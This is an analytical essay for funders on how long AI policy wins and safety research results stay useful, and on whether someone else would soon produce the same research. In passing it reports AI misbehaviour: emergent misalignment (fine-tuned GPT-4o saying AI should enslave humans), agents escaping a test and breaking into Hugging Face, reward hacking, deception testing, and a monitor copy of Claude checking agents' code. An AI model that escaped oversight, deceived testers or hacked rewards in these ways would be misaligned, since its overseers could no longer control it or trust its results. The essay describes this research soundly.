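Evidence from local votes on land conservation is more encouraging for the losing side. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines votes in US towns and cities on whether to spend money on preserving open land, for instance by approving a bond so the town can buy a farm before a developer does. The data cover 1,640 referendums in 1,031 municipalities from 1988 to 2012, and 351 of those municipalities held more than one.

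They also compared narrow winners with narrow losers, but they counted the referendums held and passed over the next five years. Towns that had narrowly lost a vote held 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly won one, and passed 0.28 more. About 0.3 of the 0.47 extra referendums came within the first year. Gill and colleagues report that second attempts succeeded about half the time.

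Losing narrowly seems to have done the cause little harm. Where the first proposal had failed by less than ten points, the next one improved its margin by almost eleven. Voters may warm to an idea they have seen before. The improvement may also be luck evening out, because a proposal that narrowly fails in a place that generally likes open land was probably unlucky. Gill and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Among towns whose first proposal failed, moving the next vote to a presidential election, when more people turn out, was associated with a better margin.

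The 0.47 is a difference between losing and winning towns. The paper goes a little too far when it says this means nearly half of the losing towns try again, because winning towns also sometimes went back to their voters to ask for more money. As the paper notes in a footnote, the design can't show whether the losers held more votes or the winners held fewer.

This study and the Freitas-Groff study may be compatible, even though the first appears to support the bring-forward convention and the second appears to refute it. Defeated campaigners in this study are back within a year or two and often win, whereas a defeat in the Freitas-Groff study still matters after a century. But with 0.28 extra wins per narrow loss, most losses were not reversed. If each extra win had fully made up for the defeat, the gap between winning and losing towns would have shrunk from 100 points to about 72 after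 five years. That would fit well with the early part of Freitas-Groff's curve, where many losers catch up before interest fades and the rest stay where they are. The 28-point fall is also close to the one third that his two estimates imply, although this may be a coincidence, since the policies, places and periods all differ.

A second attempt is also easier with land votes than with most laws, because campaigners can ask for a different sum or propose a different farm. The database doesn't show whether a town's second vote was about the same land, so some apparent second attempts may be new projects, proposed after the first farm became a housing estate. Gill and colleagues found that, even with later wins, land funding in places that failed the first time never caught up, on average, with funding in places that passed.

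For a funder, this suggests that a defeated policy would often pass within a few years anyway, but much less often after that. If a bill has had no successor ten years after its defeat, a funder shouldn't assume that one will eventually appear.

For a law on AI risk, the convention and the referendum evidence disagree most if the critical period is far off. Under a four-year convention, a law has its full effect for four years and then no counterfactual effect. In the referendum evidence, the effect starts to shrink at once, but a large part of it remains for decades. If the critical period comes three years after passage, the convention slightly overstates the law's effect. If it comes after fifteen years, the convention counts no effect, while the referendum evidence suggests one of 40 points or more. Whether the effect persists for 50 years or 100 makes no difference in either case.

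### Where the long estimates stop applying

Close referendums make a good natural experiment, but the bill grant isn't aimed at a referendum. Freitas-Groff also collected data on laws in Congress and on referendums abroad, and used existing data on state legislation. He found a similar pattern in all of them, though the samples were smaller and ended earlier. The pattern was weaker where there was room to bargain, which a referendum on abolishing the death penalty, for example, doesn't offer. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes, which legislators can set at any level.

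If a weaker law would probably have passed later anyway, the team behind the stronger law should get credit only for the difference between the two from that point on. Suppose a frontier-AI law reduces risk by some amount each year, and without the team's work, a diluted law that reduces risk 60 percent as much would have passed two years later. The team gets full credit for the first two years and 40 percent credit after that, because the diluted law would have achieved the rest.

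Popular proposals are also more likely to come back after a defeat. In a later version of the paper, Freitas-Groff simulated changing the result of a vote while holding voters' support fixed. For proposals with more than 55 percent support, persistence after 100 years was about a quarter smaller, which would reduce a 40-point gap to about 30 points. States that require a supermajority allow a rougher check, because a proposal there can fail with well over half the vote. Such proposals were perhaps more likely to pass later, particularly in the first decade, but the estimates were noisy. Many Americans say they want AI regulated, so a funder should expect winning a vote on AI policy to have a somewhat smaller lasting effect.

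Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy was in place, but he did not measure how much effect it had, whether officials enforced it, whether companies found a way round it, or how many hens were still in cages. He also counted close versions of the same policy but may have missed looser substitutes. For example, a state that rejects an animal welfare law might shrink its farming industry in some other way, with much the same result for the animals. He thinks such substitution is rare, because it should be more common for some topics than for others, and the results barely vary by topic.

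He adds that when policies last this long, changes in technology may limit their effects more than politics does. This is a serious concern for AI law, where a rule might apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the rule can remain in force for a century but cover a smaller share of dangerous systems each year.

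A higher level of government can also undo a local win. In 2018, 64 percent of voters in Fargo, North Dakota, backed adopting approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city used it for three election cycles. In April 2025 the state legislature banned the system across the state, according to a campaigner's page, *Initiative Constitutional Amendment*. State AI laws face the same danger from the federal drafts that would override them.

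### Executive Order 14110

AI policy is too new for anyone to repeat the referendum study on it, but four well-known decisions have already been repealed, defeated or delayed. President Biden signed the first, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

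The repeal of this order is an example of decay, and about as fast as decay gets. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so its survival depends on who wins the next election. Yet most orders survive. Freitas-Groff mentions research that found an even lower rate of repeal for executive orders than for the policies in his own study. That research doesn't show whether a later president would have issued the same orders, so it answers only half of the funder's question. The repealed order was also unusually prominent, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that policies with more public attention are less likely to last.

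Some of what officials did under the order outlived it. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute within days of the signing. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its emphasis, but kept it testing models. The White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI, but still told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of high-impact systems. The reporting requirement did not outlive the order, because the Commerce Department had proposed a separate regulation to make the reports regular but had not finished it.

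A team that worked only on the reporting requirement could claim credit for at most fifteen months of it. A team that helped design the institute could claim more, but only if the government would not have set one up anyway. Britain announced its own institute the same week, so the people who drafted the order were not the only ones with the idea.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's SB 1047 is an example of a failed bill being replaced by a later one. SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener.

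Anyone who valued SB 1047 by assuming it would bring frontier-AI rules to California a few years early would have overestimated the time gained, at least for the provisions that returned in SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and mandatory audits. California's new register of AI auditors is a step toward the audit requirement, but it doesn't oblige developers to hire an auditor.

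The vetoed bill shows both patterns from the referendum studies. Its transparency rules came back quickly, like the defeated land measures that were on the ballot again the next year. Its strictest rules have so far not passed, like most narrowly defeated proposals in Freitas-Groff's data, and it is too early to know whether they will pass later, as a minority of those proposals did. The bill also fits his observation that failed proposals in legislatures often return in a weaker form.

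A funder evaluating the campaign for SB 1047 afterwards would need to value those parts separately. The campaign may also have helped to cause SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models, and their report informed SB 53. If he would not have done so without SB 1047, the campaign deserves some credit for the later law. A funder who treated SB 53 purely as something that would have happened anyway would then wrongly subtract its value from the campaign's.

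### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act has been law since August 2024, but most of its requirements were set to start later. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. High-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, had until August 2027. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

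This change delays the duties by sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second. It is neither decay nor replacement, because legislators did not repeal the duties or put another law in their place. The bring-forward convention works rather well here, with the delay counted as a loss. A campaigner who had valued the high-risk rules at a certain amount per year should subtract sixteen months' worth for the first group, and nothing else unless the EU postpones the rules again or weakens them in the meantime.

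The AI Act was in force throughout, so someone who checked only that would have missed all this. Sixteen months without rules on hiring software allows whatever unfairness those rules would have prevented in that time. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can undo its own policy without a legislature. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised in it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

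Anthropic removed the pledge after about two years and five months, which counts as decay. The same version added published safety roadmaps and risk reports, but these serve a different purpose. In a risk report, the company discloses how dangerous it thinks its models are, while the pledge was supposed to stop it from building dangerous ones. Freitas-Groff guessed that corporate policies would prove less persistent than laws, though he had no comparable estimates and said he was very uncertain. One case can't settle whether he was right. But the reason for the change is likely to apply to other companies, because a promise to stop becomes harder to keep as rivals catch up, and it only matters when it is hard to keep.

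The timing also exposes a weakness in SB 53, which had taken effect less than two months earlier. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and explain why. Anthropic could therefore remove its strongest commitment without any change to the law. SB 53 may still be in force in fifty years, but a researcher would have to read the companies' frameworks to find out whether it has any effect.

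### A starting estimate for the bill grant

These four cases are a poor guide to the average AI rule, because people remember them for what went wrong. Rules that stay in force, such as a procurement standard, rarely make the news. The four cases are also prominent ones in a field with a lot of money at stake, and prominence was one of the few things that predicted lower persistence in the referendum data.

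For a federal statute, a funder could still start from the referendum results and assume that a narrow win raises the chance of having the law by about 70 percentage points after five years and by 40 to 50 after twenty. The five-year figure relies on votes about farmland, and both figures should be lower if the bill is popular or a weaker version is already in circulation. If the other party opposes an executive order, most of its value will come from its effects before the next change of president and from any institutions it leaves behind. There is no good data on how long companies keep voluntary pledges, and a funder who counts on one for longer than two or three years should have a specific reason to think the company will keep it under pressure from competitors.

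## How long does a research result stay useful?

The research grant needs a similar estimate. Suppose its researchers publish a method for detecting when a model is hiding something from its testers. Developers could use it on every model they build for decades, and no legislature can repeal it. Cotton-Barratt treats lasting usefulness as the normal case for knowledge. A solved problem brings "a continuing stream" of benefits because people gain something each time they use the answer.

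The benefits can also stop, or never start. Developers may change how they build models so much that the method no longer works. They may never adopt it, because it slows down testing or because they haven't heard of it, although someone may still pick it up years later. The knowledge may also be lost. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) describes how research software stops working when nobody maintains it. The software also becomes hard to find, because digital libraries index the papers while the code is on sites such as GitHub. Finally, the question may stop mattering. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and researchers studied whether releasing it would be safe. Once OpenAI released it that November, nobody needed advice on that decision.

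New models are much more likely to make results obsolete in some kinds of research than in others. The table ranks six outputs of AI safety work, starting with those that depend most on one generation of models.

| Output | What usually ends its usefulness |
|---|---|
| Measurement of a named model | The developer replaces the model |
| Benchmark | Models score too high, or the questions turn out to be faulty |
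| Training method | Developers switch to another way of training |
| General experimental method | Researchers lose the access it needs, or models work too differently inside |
| Proof or concept | Its assumptions no longer describe real systems |
| Trained researcher | The person leaves the field |

The order is a judgement about dependence, not value. A test of a model due for release next week can be worth more than a theorem.

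### Measurements of a named model

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help. OpenAI published the result in March 2023, when it released the model. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were escaping a test and breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4's retirement for that October. The result is still true of GPT-4, but it doesn't provide reassurance about current models.

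The most detailed counts of how quickly developers retire the models that researchers study come from medicine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched about 61,000 abstracts for the names of language models that researchers had applied to a biomedical task. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models. In 42 percent of these, the developer had retired the model before the paper appeared or was due to do so within two years. For mentions of models with a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Retirement stops other people from checking a finding, though it doesn't make the finding false. Anyone can keep running a model whose weights are public, but such models made up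 only 12 percent of the mentions.

Researchers are also moving on from models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and counted only papers that used the model as a research tool. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after 4.0 years, compared with 1.5 years for models released in 2023. The time that use stayed above half its peak fell by 23 percent with each later release year, or about two thirds over four release years. Part of this trend could come from the data ending in 2025, because recent models that are still gaining users have no peak to measure and are left out of the estimate. But the trend weakened only a little when Trišović required a longer record for each model.

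Many papers test models that are already outdated by the time the paper appears. By mid-2026, the newest model family named in a medical paper was on average about a year and a half old, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers a wider range of fields and compares the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. However, most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates also choose better models. Gringras and Salahshoor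 also point out that a large gap doesn't make a result false, because an old result might well hold for a new model.

Some claims in a paper may last longer than others. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 hand-picked studies and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. Iacono proposes that scores and rankings go out of date fastest, and that findings about people and institutions, such as whether students trust a chatbot, usually last longer. The proposal is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet.

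In one safety study, the scores changed between two rounds of testing, but the top and bottom of the ranking did not. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports attacks on eight releases from four model families. In the second round, the attacks succeeded more often against GPT and Claude models and less often against Pixtral and Qwen models. Claude models were still the least harmful family, and Pixtral models the most harmful.

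### A finding that only partly carried over

A surprising result about one model is much more useful if it also holds for others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. This looked like a general danger of training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

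Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again on all six tests. They also trained twelve open models from four families, each with two random seeds. Only two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect with both seeds. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions another study of open models, in which well under 1 percent of answers were misaligned.

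The original finding isn't necessarily out of date. Only two of the twelve models showed the effect consistently, but they were among the largest, so the finding may be more relevant to the most capable systems than that count suggests. The effect also depends on details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

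Newer models also give mixed results. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) covers a related effect, in which the bad examples are in the prompt instead of the training data. Grok 4.1, released in late 2025, picked up bad behaviour from such examples, but some models from 2026 did not. After less than two years, emergent misalignment no longer holds up well as a claim about language models in general, but it has remained useful as a research subject. In October 2026, researchers were still using it to study which parts of a model produce bad behaviour.

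### Benchmarks

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, can outlast the models it first tested, but not for long if models improve quickly. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them. Epoch later corrected errors that affected 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole, and in June 2026 it issued a new Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on this set and then solved the last problem that no AI system had managed. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

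OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024 and stopped using it about eighteen months later, in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the benchmark. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could mean only that a model remembered more answers.

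Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, by the uncertainty one would expect in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ standard error

saturation = *e*^(−*R*²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. It was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. By this standard, 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant. But Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with fairly recent scores, which left out old ones that everyone had abandoned, so the real effect of age may be larger.

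The figure of 29 also depends on a choice in the calculation. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to calculate uncertainty, so that huge benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 85 percent. With the square root, its saturation is about 0.8, which they class as high. With the full 400, it is about 0.01, which they class as low. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes, although their order changed little. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

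Benchmarks of factual knowledge can also go out of date because the world changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used benchmarks had outdated answers.

A funder can't use any of these lifetimes to estimate how long the research grant's method will last. A benchmark stops being useful when models get better at its tasks, but a safety method lasts until models change in ways that break it. FrontierMath Tier 4 ended because models had become better at mathematics, which didn't by itself make any technique for inspecting them obsolete. Suppose the grant's researchers test their method on models with planted secrets, and after two years it finds every secret. The test is then saturated, but the method is more useful than ever. Akhtar and colleagues likewise note that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that the task is solved.

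### Methods, proofs and people

Some training methods have outlasted many benchmarks. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, without the separate model of human preferences that the usual method required. In September 2026, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* still compared a new safety method with DPO, on models from 2025. This is good evidence that researchers still know and use DPO, but weaker evidence that they should, because a method can remain the standard comparison after better ones exist.

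A method can stay useful longer than the tools built with it. Researchers often train one model to grade the answers of others. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most graders trained on the answers of today's models had trouble grading answers from newer models, though they graded those from older models fairly well. Continuing to train the graders as new answers came in gave more balanced results. If the research grant produces a trained detector, somebody may have to pay to retrain it for each generation of models.

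General experimental methods are less tied to any one model. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 by changing the model's internal signals and watching how its output changed. Researchers developed this into activation patching, in which they copy signals from one run of a model into another. If the answer changes, the part they copied helped cause it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applied the idea to three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model. Replacing the contributions of five attention heads (components that move information between words) with those of the original model made misaligned answers less common, while replacing comparable heads had less effect. The technique has been useful for six years, but it requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders for their best systems.

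Concepts can last longer still. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. A cleaning robot, for example, might cover up a mess instead of removing it. Ten years later, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still lists reward hacking as a problem with both DPO and the older method.

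In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can adopt any behaviour, including random behaviour, it can always exploit an imperfect measure of its goal, apart from trivial cases. No new model can make this proof false, but it could become less relevant, because the result need not hold for systems whose training limits them to a small range of behaviours.

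The usefulness of trained researchers depends least on any one generation of models, because they can learn about the next one. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, in the winter of 2022–23. He then co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, in 2023. In September 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor drew on Apollo's work on why tests can underestimate models. But one successful founder is weak evidence about the average trainee, who may leave the field after a year or two.

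### How quickly researchers stop citing papers

Citations are a cruder measure of usefulness, but they cover whole fields. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, which deals with computers and human language. Citations peaked a year after publication, then fell by roughly 16 percent a year, halving about every four years. Highly cited papers continued to be cited for longer.

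In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) compared the age of cited work across fields, using about 300,000 papers from 2013 to 2022. In machine learning, the average age fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years. In the mathematics of partial differential equations, it rose from 14.9 to 17.2 years, which is some support for ranking proofs as durable. Nguyen and Eger think that AI researchers cite newer work because the field produces new knowledge so quickly. The number of machine-learning papers in their data also grew about twentyfold, so there was far more recent work to cite.

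In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) found that many fields had recently shifted towards citing newer work. They doubt that growth in the number of papers is the reason, because the shift persisted after they adjusted for it. But they adjusted by dividing the average age of citations by the logarithm of the number of papers. In a growing field, this makes the adjusted age fall even faster, so the adjustment can't show whether growth caused the fall.

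Researchers can also cite a paper without using its results. By Trišović's count, only about a fifth of the papers that cited a language model used it as a research tool. But researchers often stop citing an idea once everyone knows it, even if they still use it. A four-year half-life for citations could therefore overstate or understate how long results stay useful. Safety papers are only a small part of these fields, so their half-life may differ.

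For the research grant, a funder should first ask what the research will produce. A score for one model will probably be useful for a year or two. A trained detector may last for one or two generations of models, or longer if someone keeps retraining it. A technique that others can apply to new models might last five years or more, as DPO and activation patching suggest, though both are well known partly because they lasted. The funder could improve these guesses by paying the researchers to try the method on several model families, a test on which emergent misalignment did poorly. The start date also matters because a research opportunity can close. For example, researchers could no longer study new models' written reasoning if those models stopped reasoning in readable text.

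## Would someone else have produced the research soon afterwards?

A research grant usually gets credit only for the time before someone else would have found the same result, so a funder has to estimate how long that is and how valuable it is to have the result in the meantime.

### How far a dollar moves the date

Cotton-Barratt's estimate for nuclear fusion, about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar, comes from a model of this kind. Suppose the world spends *R* dollars a year on a problem, and researchers will solve it once spending reaches some unknown total. An extra dollar today then brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years, or about six thousandths of a second if *R* is $5 billion. If the solution is worth *B* dollars a year, the extra dollar produces *B*/*R* dollars of benefit. With the same *R* and *B* at $1,000 billion, that is $200.

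The $200 would be right if a solution were certain to arrive this year. But it may never arrive, and if it takes twenty years, annual spending will have grown by then and the dollar will have gained less time. To allow for both, Cotton-Barratt needs four more quantities:

- *z*, total spending so far
- *y*, some larger total
- *p*, the chance of a solution by the time total spending reaches *y*
- *f*, the yearly growth rate of spending

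He assumes that each doubling of total spending between *z* and *y* is equally likely to bring the solution. (His text describes the difficulty as uniform between the two, but his results only follow if it is uniform on a logarithmic scale.) If spending grows steadily, the total takes about ln(*y*/*z*)/*f* years to get from *z* to *y*, and each of those years has the same chance of success, about *p* × *f*/ln(*y*/*z*). If the solution comes in year *n*, the extra dollar will have brought it forward by 1/(*R*(1 + *f*)^*n*) years. Multiplying the chance by the time gained and by *B*, then adding up the years, gives approximately

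value per dollar ≈ (*B*/*R*) × *p*/ln(*y*/*z*)

The growth rate cancels out because faster growth makes an early solution more likely but also makes the extra dollar a smaller share of later spending.

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt takes *p* as 0.5 and *y*/*z* as 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.6. The result is (1,000/5) × 0.5/4.6, or about $22. He finds it reassuring that the hardest number to guess, how much more work the problem needs, affects the result only through its logarithm. If an even chance of success required a thousand times the spending so far instead of a hundred, the result would fall only to about $14.

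He also counts the money that other funders save, since they can stop paying once researchers have solved the problem. This usually adds little. If fusion spending grows at the rate of interest and the other funders use their savings 80 percent as well as he would, the savings add about nine cents to the $22.

For the research grant, *R* is spending on the particular problem, which is much less than spending on AI safety as a whole. If other groups spend $10 million a year on detecting what models hide, a grant of $1 million brings a solution forward by about five weeks. If they spend $1 million a year, the same grant brings it forward by roughly a year.

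### A benefit that depends on a deadline

A constant *B* is reasonable for fusion, where solving the problem a year earlier gives us an extra year of cheap power. But a method meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be ready when the critical period begins, so having it a year earlier matters only if the period begins during that year.

Let *L* be the loss that the method would prevent, δ the time gained in years, and *h* the chance per year that the critical period begins around then. For a small gain,

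value ≈ *L* × *h* × δ

With a gain of five weeks and an *h* of 10 percent a year, the grant has about a 1 percent chance of preventing the whole loss. With an *h* of 1 percent, the chance is one in a thousand. In effect, *L* × *h* replaces Cotton-Barratt's constant *B*, and it can vary by a factor of ten depending on when the method would arrive.

His other assumptions are also doubtful here, though they probably matter less. He assumes that other funders don't react to what this one does, and he admits that this could be wrong in either direction. A promising first result may attract more money, or it may convince others that someone already has the problem covered. He also assumes that the solution arrives all at once, but a detector that catches half of what models hide is already useful. And he assumes that spending grows steadily, which is a poor description of a field where machines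 may soon do much of the research.

### How often two teams find the same thing

At least two chemists discovered oxygen independently. Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas in Sweden in about 1772, and Joseph Priestley made it in England in 1774. Scheele's book didn't come out until 1777, after Priestley had published, so the rest of the world would have learnt about the gas just as soon without Scheele. But Priestley mistakenly thought it was ordinary air stripped of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Antoine Lavoisier worked out the gas's role in burning, which neither Scheele nor Priestley could have done in his place.

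Sociologists have spent a century collecting cases in which several people made the same discovery independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of some 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled by 1922. He thought discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He also found that many people had reached this idea independently.

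These lists show that replacement happens but not how often, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. The lists can also undercount replacement, because researchers who see their result in someone else's paper may abandon their own, and historians then can't count them.

Measuring the rate requires a field where it is easy to tell whether two teams are doing the same work, and where the team that finishes second leaves a record. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive keeps a deposit secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If two teams have deposited nearly the same protein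 before either structure is public, the second team would almost certainly have produced the result without the first.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. In one of them, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited an almost identical one a week later. The archive released the first in June and the second in August. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have waited two months longer. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and gathered 52 citations in five years, against 39 for the Leiden paper in a less prestigious journal. A funder who judged the Irvine project by its citations would have considered it a great success without seeing how little time it saved.

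The true rate of replacement must be higher than 5 percent, because the count includes only teams that had finished their work when the winner's structure came out. Teams that were a year behind or had not yet started would also have produced the result. But researchers seem to overestimate the danger of being beaten at the last moment. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The 822 who replied put the chance at 27 percent, while the rate in the records was about 3 percent. Only 9 percent of those asked responded, and those more worried about being beaten may have been more willing to answer.

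Important results are also more replaceable. Hill and Stein's second paper, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), reports that structures with greater scientific potential attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster but to a lower standard. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive races deposited their work two months sooner than teams on lower-priority proteins. A funder who joins a crowded race may therefore bring the result forward only slightly and encourage everyone to hurry. But if the rival's version would have been worse, a careful team deserves credit for the difference in quality, which could last much longer than two months.

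Counting only exact duplicates would make AI safety research look less replaceable than it is. Two groups working on the same protein are looking for one right structure, but two groups looking for hidden behaviour in models will seldom build the same detector. Each group can still replace the other if either detector would work for a developer.

### Discoveries that nobody else was near

For some discoveries, nobody else seems to have been close behind. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948, about twenty years after the closest earlier work, and in the meantime nobody seems to have got much nearer to its central theorems. The logician Richard Montague helped to create modern formal semantics by applying the tools of logic to the meaning of ordinary sentences. Linguists might have waited a long time for someone else with his training to try it. Researchers noticed that mould could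 kill bacteria decades before anyone developed penicillin as a medicine.

It is hard to be sure about any of these. Shannon's field was attracting many talented people in the 1940s, and Norbert Wiener published a similar measure of information the same year as Shannon. A competitor six months from the answer would have had little reason to say so afterwards.

The clearest evidence comes from discoveries that people overlooked and later made again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The 34-year gap suggests that nobody else was close to the same discovery, but Mendel's paper also had little effect during those years because it was neglected. A discovery deserves decades of credit only if others would have taken decades to make it and people use it in the meantime.

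Before making a grant, a funder can't observe how long someone else would take to produce the same research, but can look for signs. If an idea has been technically possible for years but very few people have tried it, it may well remain neglected for several more. The same is true of an approach that needs an unusual combination of skills, as Montague's did. If three well-funded companies are hiring for the same problem, a long lead is unlikely. Even if nobody else is working on a project, AI systems may soon be able to do it.

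### When the rival is a machine

In structural biology, AI already produces some results that researchers would otherwise have had to produce themselves. In 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and a year later the company had published predictions for over 200 million proteins. A prediction doesn't replace every experiment, but it often gives biologists a usable structure that would once have taken months or years to determine.

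AI companies now want machines to do alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using its model Claude to research scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

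For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result on a forum that all five could read before trying again.

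The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40 to 85 percent would have closed three quarters of its gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also forbade the agents to train the model on answers from a stronger one, and had a second copy of Claude read the agents' code to enforce the rules.

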